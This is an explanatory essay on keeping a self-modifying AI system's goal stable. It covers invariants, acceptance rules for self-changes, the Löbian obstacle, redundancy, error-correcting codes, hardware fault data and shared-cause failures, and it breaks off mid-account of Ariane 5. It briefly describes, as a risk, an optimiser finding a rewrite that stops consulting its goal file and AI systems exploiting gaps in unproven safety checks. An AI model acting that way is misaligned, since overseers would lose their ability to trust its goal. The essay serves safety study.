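# Goal stability under self-modification: redundancy, robust design and provable invariance

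## What it means for a self-modifying system to keep its goal

A self-modifying system is a computer system that can change its own code, memory, instructions or weights (the numbers that training sets inside a neural network), or build a replacement for itself. Any such change is a self-modification, and the version that runs after it is the successor. Goal stability means that every successor pursues what the first version pursued. The opposite is drift, an unintended change in what the system actually pursues.

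Computer scientists have dreamed of software that improves itself since their field began (Yampolskiy, 2015). The worry about goals comes from supposing that they succeed. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) disputes the usual argument that, because better capabilities help with almost any goal, a system that can improve itself will do so repeatedly until nobody can control the result. If that argument is right, the system's goal after its last rewrite matters more than its original goal. The problem doesn't depend on superintelligence, though, and a simple program illustrates it just as well.

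A self-modifying program might plan delivery rounds for a medicine wholesaler. Its goal is stored in a file: deliver every order to its pharmacy by 11:00, using as little fuel as possible. Another part of the program, the planner, reads the file, works out candidate routes, scores them and sends the best ones to the drivers. The program is allowed to rewrite the planner but not the file. It tries a faster search method, finds that it gives better routes on last month's orders, and adopts it. The file is unchanged, but that doesn't settle whether the program has kept its goal, because the file affects deliveries only through the planner, which has changed.

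### Text, machinery and behaviour

The file is the goal specification, the stored text, code or data that defines what a system should pursue. It can change while the rest of the system stays the same. In ASCII, the digits 1 and 9 differ by a single bit, so one flipped bit on the disk can turn 11:00 into 19:00, and a planner that still works correctly will then deliver in the evening.

The part of the system that interprets the text can change too. Suppose the new planner measures lateness in whole hours and rounds down. A van that arrives at 11:59 now counts as punctual. The file itself is unchanged, so any check that compares it with a backup will pass.

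The goal's text and the machinery that reads it can both change without anything going wrong. A rewrite might store times as minutes after midnight, so that 11:00 becomes 660, and adjust the planner to match. The vans would still arrive when they always did. If only half of that rewrite takes effect, the planner has a number it can't read properly. Behaviour can also go wrong when neither the text nor the machinery changes. If the wholesaler takes on pharmacies one time zone to the east, 11:00 on the depot's clock is noon at those pharmacies.

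Behaviour has to be used carefully as a standard, because a better planner is supposed to send the vans along different routes. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), an AI theorist whose work started much of this discussion, describes a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a strange city. The visitor can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns. Yudkowsky uses "target" to mean the region into which a system steers the future. A designer wants the target to stay fixed while the choice of turns improves. The target is harder to check than a file, and much harder to write down.

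### Improbable change and excluded change

There are two quite different assurances that a designer might offer about any of this.

One meaning of keeping a goal is that the probability of the goal changing is at most *p*. This bound depends on a model of errors and has no meaning without one. The model must specify what can go wrong, how often, over what period, and whether one failure makes another more likely.

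The other claim is that no permitted step changes the property. Whenever the property holds in a state the assumptions allow, it still holds after every step the rules permit from that state. A single permitted step that breaks the property refutes the claim, even if that step would be extremely rare.

While the assumptions hold, the claim about every case is the stronger one. If only permitted steps ever happen, and the property held at the outset, the chance of a change is zero. Once the assumptions can fail, neither claim implies the other:

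- No permitted rewrite touches the goal file, but the disk corrupts it one year in two.
- The disk never errs, but one permitted rewrite in a billion erases the file, and the program picks its rewrites at random.

The permitted steps can't change the goal of the system on the faulty disk, but disk faults are still likely to change it. If the disk is perfect, a change of goal is very unlikely at any single rewrite, though nothing rules it out.

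The example assumes that rewrites are chosen at random, but a self-modifying program searches for rewrites that score well. If a planner that never has to consult a goal file runs slightly faster, a search for speed will lead directly to that one rewrite in a billion, and the low probability calculated for random rewrites won't apply. *Provably safe systems* (2023) makes a more adversarial version of this argument, saying that where no mathematical proof of safety exists, malicious AI systems will very likely find the gaps and exploit them. Ordinary optimisation seems sufficient to do this without malice. The same work distinguishes a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people have extremely high confidence that it is. A system might turn out to be safe when a doubtful model gives a low *p*, but that figure can't justify extremely high confidence. A proof about rewrites also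 won't protect the disk.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, a study of how long institutions run by AI could stay the same, reports that its authors know of no specific credible objection to total stability, but also that they lack arguments that would "knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift". Failing to find an objection is some evidence that drift is unlikely, but it doesn't rule out any source of drift.

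### Invariants

An invariant is a property that holds at the start and after every permitted step. Provable invariance means that a property can be proved mathematically, from stated assumptions, to be an invariant. The proof uses induction, which a counter can illustrate.

The counter starts at 0, and its only operation adds 2, so its value is always even. To prove this, note first that 0 is even. If the value is even at some step, it equals 2*k* for some whole number *k*, and the next value is 2*k* + 2 = 2(*k* + 1), which is also even. The value is therefore even after every step. Running the counter for a million steps would check only those million values, whereas the same proof covers any number of steps.

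Some true properties can't be proved directly by induction. "The value is never 7" is also true of this counter, but knowing only that the value isn't 7 doesn't rule out 5, and the next value after 5 is 7. One has to prove the stronger property that the value is always even, which implies that it is never 7. Designers of real systems should expect the same problem. "The vans are never late" may well be true of the delivery program but unprovable until someone finds the right stronger statement about how the planner reads times.

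The counter also shows what happens when an assumption behind a proof fails. If a hardware fault turns 6 into 7, the next values are 9, 11 and 13, and the counter stays odd for good, because adding 2 preserves oddness as reliably as evenness. A different counter might round down to the nearest even number before each addition. It would be even again one step after the fault, though its count might be off by two from that of an undisturbed counter. This second design is robust, meaning that it keeps working despite errors of a limited size or returns to its proper state after them. Invariance and robustness are separate properties, and the plain counter has only the first.

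So far the counter's operation has been fixed, but a self-modifying system can change its own operation. If the counter replaced its instruction "add 2" with "add 4", its value would stay even; if it chose "add 3", it would not. The induction therefore needs a stronger property, that the value is even and the current instruction adds an even number, and something has to check that each replacement preserves it. The procedure that decides whether to adopt a proposed modification is the acceptance rule. It is sound if it never accepts a change it should reject, and complete if it never rejects a change it should accept. A rule that accepts only "add 4" is sound here but not complete, since it rejects "add 6". A rule that rejects every change is also sound, but the system it guards will never improve. Forethought makes a similar observation about whole societies: it is especially confident that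 a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because that is compatible with complete stagnation.

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, looks for systems that can upgrade themselves in ways their earlier versions would not have foreseen while preserving certain critical invariants. The goal itself need not be one of these invariants, since the paper, as its title indicates, treats moderated goal evolution as an alternative to goal stability. In either case, someone has to state what must survive each self-modification and then show that it does.

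### Where the question came from

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that machines would eventually become able to raise their own intelligence, and would then leave humans far behind. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from that prediction. The prediction is about ability and leaves open what happens to a machine's goal as it improves itself. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), written for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was an early book-length treatment of that question. "Friendly" there means, roughly, that the system's actions benefit humans and don't harm them.

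Yudkowsky answered the obvious objection, that a system with access to its own code could delete the goal its programmers gave it, by arguing that being able to do so doesn't give it a motive. A system that judges actions by its current goal will judge a change of goal in the same way, and will expect that adding hostile content to its goals leads to hostile results. In the better-known version, from the later chapter, Yudkowsky would not knowingly swallow a pill that made murder enjoyable, because Yudkowsky currently prefers that people not die. The argument seems right, but it assumes that the system evaluates changes by its present goal and foresees their effects. The delivery program had no motive to start arriving at 11:59, and did so because of a rounding error that last month's orders happened not to expose.

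In the 2001 text, Yudkowsky also asked for a goal system that could survive bits flipped by radiation, changes that had reached only part of the system, and any number of programming mistakes. He argued that a goal system that couldn't survive these errors was probably too fragile to survive a redesign of the mind around it. Surviving them may be necessary for keeping a goal, but it isn't sufficient. For example, an error-correcting code will protect the delivery file from flipped bits but won't stop a planner from misreading it.

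Yudkowsky also made a more ambitious claim, that a good design restores itself. If someone replaces a fast sorting algorithm in a self-improving system with a slow one, he argued, the system will switch back once it notices, and if someone deletes the algorithm, the system will reinvent it. This is plausible for sorting, because the system can time the two algorithms, but it has no comparable test for the goal itself. Yudkowsky granted that his argument so far covered only subgoals, the intermediate aims that serve a final goal. He hoped to extend it to final goals, but allowed that some circularity might be irreducible, since the goal system as a whole judges its own parts. The sound parts may then repair a damaged one, but it is much less clear what would repair damage to the parts that do the judging.

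In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) included the technical problem of maintaining "a well-specified abstract invariant in a self-modifying goal system" among the requirements for Friendly AI. He contrasted self-modification by deduction, which keeps the invariant with a probability close to 100%, with probabilistic methods such as directed evolution that keep no fixed target. He rated this problem "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint". He thought the hard part was finding an invariant worth keeping, because a system that faithfully preserves the aim of making humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

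The warning about bad invariants has held up better than the optimism about maintaining them. In a 2013 MIRI draft, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a problem they named the Löbian obstacle. A consistent proof system cannot prove in general that whatever it proves is true, so an agent that relies on proof cannot simply approve a successor that reasons as it does. An agent design is said to tile if its agents can approve successors of the same design, which can then do the same.

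Yudkowsky's chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", drafted in 2006 and published in 2008 in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, popularized the idea of provable stability by comparing it to chip design. After using the pill to discuss motive, Yudkowsky turned to mistakes. A manufacturer can't patch a chip with 155 million transistors after it has shipped, so engineers prove the design correct beforehand. A human chooses the next lemma (an intermediate result), a complex theorem prover generates the formal steps that lead to it, and a simple verifier checks each step. Humans alone would miss errors in a proof of ten billion steps, and the provers of 2006 faced too many possibilities to find such a proof without human guidance. With a mechanical verifier, a proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as a proof of ten steps. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced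 AI might combine inventiveness and checking when it rewrote its own code, and so remain "knowably stable in its goals" through a large number of modifications.

Yudkowsky offered this as one possible way and said that the chapter would not explore it in detail. The analogy is strong in showing, as the counter did, that length need not reduce certainty. It is weaker elsewhere, because nobody has a definition of most goals worth having that is as exact as the one engineers can write for a chip's multiplication, and because the chip doesn't redesign the verifier that passed it.

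Without proof, each rewrite can introduce a slight error that carries over to the next. In a blog post on approximate goal preservation, Goertzel (2020) describes how a system might repeatedly replace its goals with improved versions until small errors compound into something totally different from the starting point. Goertzel tentatively concludes, on mathematical grounds, that the goals of an extremely powerful mind may nevertheless stay approximately the same in spirit, which is much weaker than invariance.

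A goal can also be stable without being good, because the reasoning that protects a good goal from revision protects a bad one too. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of a serial killer who grows more intelligent and disciplined, and is likely to become more dangerous rather than kinder.

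### The order in which the problems arrive

The first and easiest problem for the designer of the delivery program is that the file can decay. The remedy is redundancy, which means keeping several copies, or running several units, so that the healthy ones can outvote and repair the few that fail. This works very well as long as the copies fail separately. It can break down when there is a shared cause, meaning one event or flaw that makes several copies fail together, such as a faulty update sent to all of them, so the designer has to look for shared causes next. Even if the file stays intact, the planner may still misread it, so the designer also needs a way to notice changes in behaviour. The number of rewrites then matters too, because a risk that is negligible in one rewrite may not be negligible over a billion.

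At that point proof becomes attractive, but it brings its own difficulties. No general method can determine what an arbitrary program will do (a consequence of Rice's theorem), so the designer must pick a design that allows proof. The rule for accepting modifications must be sound without rejecting nearly every improvement. The system will eventually propose replacing its own proof checker, which raises the Löbian obstacle. The designer must also deal with everything the proof doesn't cover, including the disk, the time zones, and whether 11:00 was the right deadline.

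## Protecting the stored specification with copies and error correction

The wholesaler's delivery file fits on one page, but suppose the wholesaler adds rules over the years until it holds a million bits, or about 125,000 characters of plain text. The program repairs the file at regular intervals, and between repairs each bit independently has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping. A single copy then picks up an average of one wrong bit per interval. Its chance of getting through an interval intact is 0.999999 raised to the millionth power, or about 37%. If any bits do flip, a program with only one copy has nothing to repair it from.

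### Voting bit by bit

The simplest remedy is to keep three copies and take, for each bit, the value that at least two of them hold. The vote is wrong only if two or more copies of that bit have flipped. If the chance of a flip is *p* = 10⁻⁶, two particular copies both flip with probability *p*². There are three possible pairs, so the vote is wrong with a probability of about 3*p*², or 3 × 10⁻¹², ignoring the negligible chance that all three flip. With five copies, three must flip, and there are ten ways to choose them, which gives about 10*p*³, or 10⁻¹⁷. With seven copies, four must flip, and there are 35 ways to choose them, which gives about 35*p*⁴, or 3.5 × 10⁻²³.

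Those figures are for one bit, but the specification has a million bits that can go wrong, and the risk recurs in every interval. With daily repairs, a billion intervals last about 2.7 million years.

| Copies | One bit wrong, one interval | Any bit wrong, one interval | Any bit wrong, a billion intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 63% | practically certain |
| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | practically certain |
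| 5 | 10⁻¹⁷ | 10⁻¹¹ | about 1% |
| 7 | 3.5 × 10⁻²³ | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Three copies are very unlikely to fail in a single interval, but over a billion intervals they should fail about 3,000 times, with the first failure after some 900 years of daily repairs. Seven copies take a little over twice the storage of three and reduce the risk of any failure over the same period to about one in 29 million. According to Forethought, the chance that random local damage changes the majority falls exponentially with the number of copies. Here each extra pair cuts it by a factor of about 300,000, but that factor depends heavily on the flip rate. If one bit in ten flipped between votes, an extra pair would cut the risk only about threefold.

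### Why copies need repair

The flip rate stays low only because the program writes the winning value back to every copy after each vote. Without that step, the flips accumulate. A bit is wrong if it has flipped an odd number of times. After *n* intervals, the probability of this is (1 − (1 − 2*p*)ⁿ)/2, which approaches one half as *n* grows.

If nobody repairs the seven copies, a majority vote among them will contain a third of a wrong bit on average after 10,000 intervals, about 1,900 wrong bits after 100,000, and about 355,000 after a million. Eventually each bit is as likely to be wrong as right, both in the copies and in the result of the vote. With repairs, the risk of any wrong bit in the vote is 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ over a billion intervals.

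More frequent repairs also reduce the risk. With seven copies, doubling the interval between repairs doubles *p* and multiplies the risk per interval by 16. There are half as many intervals in a given period, so the total risk rises eightfold. A designer can therefore gain a good deal by frequently checking copies that nothing else reads, such as old backups.

Writing the correct value back doesn't repair a broken memory cell, however. Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Corrigendum to*, a correction to their field study of server memory, classified the faults in chips from two manufacturers. Only 39% of the faults in one manufacturer's chips and 28% in the other's were probably transient. The rest came back intermittently or looked permanent, so a repair routine also has to retire faulty hardware. The routine's log of corrected errors can help identify which hardware to retire. Xie, Zhou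 and colleagues (2025), in *M2-MFP*, used patterns of corrected errors to predict failures. Their Huawei Cloud records covered more than 70,000 memory modules with corrected errors, of which more than 1,700 failed. Huawei now runs the method on over 400,000 servers.

### Checksums and hashes

Comparing seven full copies bit by bit is slow, and a checksum is usually a faster way to detect damage. A checksum is a short number that a program calculates from the data and stores beside it. If a later calculation gives a different number, something has changed. Crude checksums miss many changes. One that adds up digits gives 2 for both 11:00 and 20:00, so it would miss the three flipped bits that change one deadline to the other in ASCII.

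A cyclic redundancy check is better. It treats the data as one long polynomial, divides it by a fixed polynomial and keeps the remainder. This catches any single burst of errors no longer than the remainder. Nvidia uses these checks on the links between its graphics processors (GPUs), and the link resends the data after a mismatch. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025) found that about a third of the computing jobs that met an error on these links still finished successfully, which they credited to this checking and resending.

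Neither kind of check gives much protection against deliberate changes, because it is easy to construct a different file with the same checksum. A cryptographic hash is a longer fingerprint, commonly 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. The probability that random damage would leave a 256-bit hash unchanged is about 10⁻⁷⁷. An attacker who can replace both the file and its reference hash can still get past the check, so the reference hash also needs protection.

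A hash can reveal damage but can't repair it, so the program still needs a good copy, but only one, whereas a vote needs a majority. A single hash for the whole million-bit file would work poorly, because 63% of copies are damaged in each interval and all seven are damaged about 4% of the time. Cutting the file into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 bits, each with its own hash, works much better. The chance that a block or its hash suffers a flip in an interval is then about 1.3 in a thousand, and the chance that all seven copies of some block are damaged in the same interval, at any point in a billion intervals, is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. That is a seventh of the risk with voting, for about a quarter more storage.

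### Error-correcting codes

An error-correcting code adds check bits from which a program can work out where the damage is and reverse it, without a second copy. Richard Hamming's code of 1950 protects four data bits with three check bits. Number the seven positions from 1 to 7 and put the check bits at 1, 2 and 4. Each check bit makes the number of ones even within a group:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
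- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

If position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail and check 1 passes. Adding the numbers of the failed checks gives 6, the position to flip back. The code uses seven bits, while three copies of the same data would use twelve. But if positions 3 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 4 fail, the sum is 5, and flipping position 5 adds a third error. Much server memory uses a similar code with one more check bit, which corrects any single error and detects any double error but can't correct it.

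Codes need far less extra storage per bit over long blocks, because the number of errors in a long block is more predictable. A BCH code, from a family dating to around 1960, can correct any 20 flips in the million-bit specification with only 400 check bits. The specification suffers one flip per interval on average, and the probability of more than 20 is about 8 × 10⁻²¹. Over a billion intervals, the risk of this happening at least once is about 8 × 10⁻¹². Keeping seven copies takes six million extra bits, and the risk of failure is more than 4,000 times as high. Forethought points to the theorem behind this, Claude Shannon's noisy-channel theorem, which implies, under some assumptions, that the chance of error in long enough messages can be made arbitrarily small with only a small constant factor of extra storage. The theorem doesn't provide a way to build such codes, but the best ones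 now come close to its limit.

Long blocks are inefficient when a program needs only a small piece of the data. *Making Strong Error-Correcting Codes Work Effectively for HBM in AI Inference* (2025) considers high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside AI processors, at a raw error rate of one bit in a thousand. Codes over 32 bytes can't meet reliability targets at that rate. Codes over 2 kilobytes could in theory, but reading 32 bytes may then require reading the whole block. Xie, Ul Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the HBM Bit Cost Barrier*, combined long codes with small checks on each piece. At the same error rate, their system ran a language model at 78% of normal speed and kept at least 97% of its accuracy on one benchmark and 94% on another. That trade-off may be acceptable for tens of gigabytes of weights, but it doesn't preserve them exactly. A specification of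 125 kilobytes is small enough to get the strongest protection with almost no overhead.

Error correction can't recover information stored on a single disk if the disk burns, so copies are still needed. Forethought recommends keeping the information in many distant places and replacing any copy that an accident destroys. It argues that events large enough to defeat error correction are rare and tend to be noticeable, so there is time to restore one site before the next is lost.

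### Why stored data need not mutate like genes

A goal that a system copies for millions of years across thousands of machines need not drift as genes do, provided every machine checks a copy against its hash before using it. Genes drift because organisms pass on copying errors and selection builds on some of them, whereas the hash check stops damaged copies from spreading. The original wording can last as long as the backups and the checks do. Forethought makes a similar argument about something like a computer virus that might arise by evolution. With copying errors practically eliminated, selection would have little variation to act on, though AI systems with different histories would still supply some.

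A system seems unlikely to neglect error correction by always putting more urgent work towards its goal first, since advanced computers barely work without it and every hard disk already uses part of its space for check bits. Cells also proofread their DNA and still leave something like one error per billion letters copied, but a designer can get a much lower rate by adding a few hundred bits. Error correction protects only the text of the goal, however, and a system that learns can change its behaviour while the text stays intact.

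### Errors in computation

Even a perfect file has to pass through a processor, and processors also make mistakes, including when they run the repair routine. Forethought describes the simplest defence, which goes back to lectures John von Neumann gave in 1952. The computation is split into steps, several pieces of hardware run each step, and the most common answer becomes the input to the next step. Errors then can't accumulate from step to step, for the same reason that repaired copies don't decay.

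The number of units needed per operation grows slowly with the length of the computation. With *r* units working on each operation, the chance of a wrong majority falls exponentially in *r*, roughly as *e* to the power −*cr* for some constant *c*. The expected number of wrong majorities in a computation of *w* operations is *w* times that chance, so *r* has to grow only in proportion to log *w* to hold it steady. The corrected computation therefore takes on the order of *w* log *w* operations. If each unit errs with probability 10⁻⁶, five units per operation keep the expected number of wrong majorities in a billion operations at 10⁻⁸. A computation a billion times as long would need nine units per operation to do at least as well.

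This calculation treats the voting as faultless, but real voters are made of the same unreliable parts. Von Neumann's construction replicates the voters too, and it works only if each component's error rate is below a threshold. The component that reads out the final answer can still fail, so the result can't be more reliable than that component.

### Error rates in real hardware

Data centres could hardly run without error-correcting memory. Grunzke (2026) explains in *RAIDDR* that at the scale of Microsoft's cloud, even very rare faults add up to an unacceptable number of errors. Forethought remarks in passing that digital error correction is rare in practice because normal hardware is already so reliable, which is fair for repeated computation but not for memory.

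Beigi and colleagues measured 72 faults per billion hours of operation in one manufacturer's memory chips and 96 in the other's. At those rates, about 1.1% to 1.5% of 18-chip modules would have a fault each year. If a chip holds eight billion bits, a common size for that generation, the rate of single-bit faults is below 10⁻¹⁷ per bit per hour, and a bit would take more than ten million years to reach the one-in-a-million chance in the example. The example therefore greatly overstates the chance of isolated flips in memory.

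Its results for other kinds of damage are less discouraging. About 23% of the faults affected several bits, and the usual code for single errors failed on 17 and 23 faults per billion chip-hours. Chipkill, a stronger scheme that can reconstruct the contents of an entire failed chip, reduced both rates to zero. This is because the researchers counted only faults within a single chip, and two chips can still fail together. *Cerberus* (2026) reports that modern memory increasingly produces clusters of neighbouring wrong bits instead of isolated ones.

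Memory errors are a bigger problem in AI clusters. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites Meta's training run for Llama 3, which used 16,384 GPUs and was interrupted 72 times in 54 days by uncorrectable errors in high-bandwidth memory. The cluster had one such interruption every 18 hours, though the rate for each GPU was only about one in 34 years. Cui and colleagues followed a University of Illinois system with 848 GPUs of a slightly older generation for 855 days and found 32 double-bit memory errors. They conclude that GPU memory is over 30 times as reliable as the rest of the GPU hardware. The comparison leaves out 38,905 errors that the hardware had failed to contain, 99% of which came from a single GPU. Leaving them out is reasonable for judging a typical device, but an average rate can be very misleading for a fleet in which one broken part produces almost all the errors.

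Most consumer machines lack error-correcting memory. The Mozilla engineer gabrielesvelto designed a detector for flipped bits in Firefox crash reports and counted about 25,000 likely cases among 470,000 reports in one week of 2026. That is about 5% of reports, but the share of machines that are faulty could be well below 5%, because faulty machines crash more often and so send more reports.

Silent faults in processors are more worrying for a repair routine, because the machine gives a wrong answer and keeps running. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* that about 1,000 chips per million in Google's data centres can produce such errors. Meta (2025) reports the same rate, about one device in a thousand, compared with one in a million for the bit flips that radiation and similar disturbances used to cause.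 In tests of processors known to be defective at Google, the median rate was 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or about one every 50 days. Pre-deployment testing on one widely used platform caught only 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually found.

In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 such GPUs from ByteDance's training clusters. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of defective devices, and 40% of the faults appeared only about a year after deployment. Error-correcting memory didn't help, because the arithmetic had gone wrong before the result reached memory. When the computation that had exposed each defective GPU was rerun, some GPUs erred every time and others as rarely as once in a hundred million runs. To find defective GPUs, ByteDance now gives two groups of machines identical work and compares hashes of their intermediate results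 to locate the first difference. This adds 3% to running time.

If one machine runs the repair routine, reading the seven copies, taking the vote and writing the result back, the chance that it has a silent defect is about one in a thousand. That is far more than the 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ that the seven copies were meant to achieve. Most such defects would never affect the specification, but nobody can say how many. It is safer for seven machines to each take the vote and compare results before any of them writes. If defects are independent, the chance that four or more of the seven machines are defective is about 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹, and they would also have to make the same mistake.

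### Discrete data and independent errors

Forethought states that these methods assume discrete data. A stored bit is either 0 or 1, so a circuit that reads a slightly weak 1 can write back a full one, removing the disturbance. A continuous quantity has no exact value to return to. Suppose that seven copies of a dial setting each pick up a small random error in every interval, and that each repair sets all of them to the average. The average has a smaller error than a typical copy, but that error remains after the repair and later errors add to it. After a billion repairs, the setting will typically be off by about 12,000 times the error of one copy in one interval. Almost all AI systems today use discrete numbers, and Forethought sees no sign of that changing soon.

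The other assumption, that errors are independent, is much less secure. Raising *p* to the fourth power is valid only if a flip in one copy makes a flip in another no more likely. Forethought considers this fair for small hardware errors but not for larger disturbances, such as a meteor that hits the computer. Very small failure probabilities are also very sensitive to this assumption. A common cause that spoiled four copies at once with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ per interval would roughly quadruple the total risk for seven copies, and no test could run long enough to rule out an event that rare.

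Even if both assumptions hold exactly, the probability 35*p*⁴ is above zero for any flip rate above zero, and so is the corresponding probability for seventy copies or a better code. Four copies of the bit that separates 11:00 from 19:00 could flip on the same night, and the program would then overwrite the three correct copies to match.

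## Finding the failures that all copies share

The probability that two copies both fail is the probability that the first fails multiplied by the probability that the second fails given that the first has. The voting calculation used the same small probability for both. If one event changes every copy, the second probability is close to 1, and multiplying small probabilities gives a figure that is far too low.

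Suppose that, besides random bit flips, each interval carries a 10⁻¹⁰ probability of an event that alters all seven copies of the million-bit specification in the same way. With daily repairs, this happens about once in 27 million years. Over a billion intervals, the chance of at least one such event is 1 − (1 − 10⁻¹⁰)^1,000,000,000, or about 9.5%.

| Copies | Loss from separate flips, a billion intervals | Loss from the shared event, a billion intervals |
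|---|---|---|
| 3 | practically certain | 9.5% |
| 5 | about 1% | 9.5% |
| 7 | about 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.5% |
| 9 | about 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 9.5% |

Increasing the number of copies from seven to nine, or even nine hundred, doesn't change the last column. The shared event would have to be about three million times rarer to matter as little as random flips do with seven copies, and testing can't establish that it is that rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that at very high reliability, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently, and that the informal arguments for this assumption are too weak to substitute for an experiment.

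### The beta factor

Reliability engineers can account for shared causes with a simple method called the beta-factor model, which Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s for nuclear reactor safety systems. It assumes that a fraction β of each unit's failures come from causes that disable all the units at once, and that the rest occur independently. If each unit fails with probability *Q*, the probability that two units both fail is about ((1 − β)*Q*)² + β*Q*.

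If *Q* is one in a thousand and β is 5%, the model gives about a 51 in a million chance that two units both fail, compared with one in a million if failures were independent. A third unit lowers this only to 50 in a million, because the term β*Q* doesn't depend on the number of units. Adding units can therefore reduce the probability of failure by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 20 here.

Engineers often put β between 1% and 10%, depending on how far the units share a design, a location or a maintenance crew. It is much smaller in the specification example. A bit that the shared event alters has a total flip rate of 10⁻⁶, of which 10⁻¹⁰ is shared, so β is 0.01%, yet the shared event still accounts for nearly all the risk. If β were 1% for every bit, the specification would lose a bit to a shared flip about every 100 days. β should be far lower than that for isolated flips on disks in different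 buildings. The model is also crude, since it can't represent an event that hits four copies out of seven. But it requires the designer to state a value for β, which is implicitly assumed to be zero in the voting calculation.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Seven identical copies of a file can all fail in the same way, so a designer might hope to avoid shared failures by having different people build each unit. Software engineers call this N-version programming. Several teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a vote decides the output. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written separately also fail independently.

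Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. The task, from an aerospace company, was to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to check 15 mostly geometric conditions and return 241 results. Before the main trial, each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that a common test wouldn't remove common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A single wrong result out of the 241 counted as a failure.

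Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. The excess is about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence.

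About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true when the arithmetic has limited precision. The common faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher doesn't explain the pattern.

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students disputed the result for years. They objected that the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem small. They also cited their own experiment with six programs, where only one identical pair was found among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because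 different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that anyone had tested the UCLA programs for independence. Knight and Leveson's own programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, though they acknowledged that UCLA might have picked difficult inputs.

Knight and Leveson's best evidence was a later NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities. One of their critics, John Kelly, took part, and it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. The paper on it, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, notes that redundant hardware works because parts wear out independently, and that the same can't be assumed of design mistakes. Knight and Leveson seem to have been right about independence. Their critics may still have been right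 that stricter methods would remove many shared faults, but they had no controlled experiment to show it.

### Why separate programmers fail together

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) explains how programmers who never meet can write programs that fail together. Suppose θ(*x*) is the share of possible programmers whose program would fail on input *x*. If two programmers are chosen at random, their programs fail independently on *x*, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². Over all inputs, the chance that both fail is the average of θ², which equals the variance of θ plus the square of its average. Failures are therefore independent only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally hard.

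Inputs are rarely equally hard. Suppose that on an ordinary day one planner in a thousand would misread the wholesaler's deadlines, but that on the two days a year when the clocks change, 60% would. A single planner then fails on about 0.43% of days. If two planners' failures were independent, both would fail on about 0.002% of days. Because their failures are concentrated on the same two days, both fail on about 0.2% of days, roughly a hundred times as often. Adding planners and taking a majority vote eventually produces more failures than using a single planner. A very large panel would almost never fail on an ordinary day, but it would fail on both clock-change days, or 0.55% of days, because most of its members get those days wrong.

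Eckhardt and Lee give a similar example in which adding versions cannot push the failure rate below a certain level, and another in which seven versions do better than five or nine. In a milder case, where no input makes more than a tenth of programmers' versions fail, five versions cut failures about a hundredfold, but would have cut them more than 100,000-fold if the versions failed independently. These figures are illustrative, because Eckhardt and Lee had little data on how difficulty varies between inputs.

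### Ariane 5

If separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, identical ones almost certainly will. The first Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference units, which measure a rocket's position and motion, so that one could take over if the other broke down. They had the same hardware and ran the same software, much of it from Ariane 4. On 4 June 1996, about 37 seconds after engine ignition began, that software tried to convert a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. The number was too big because Ariane 5 picked up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4.

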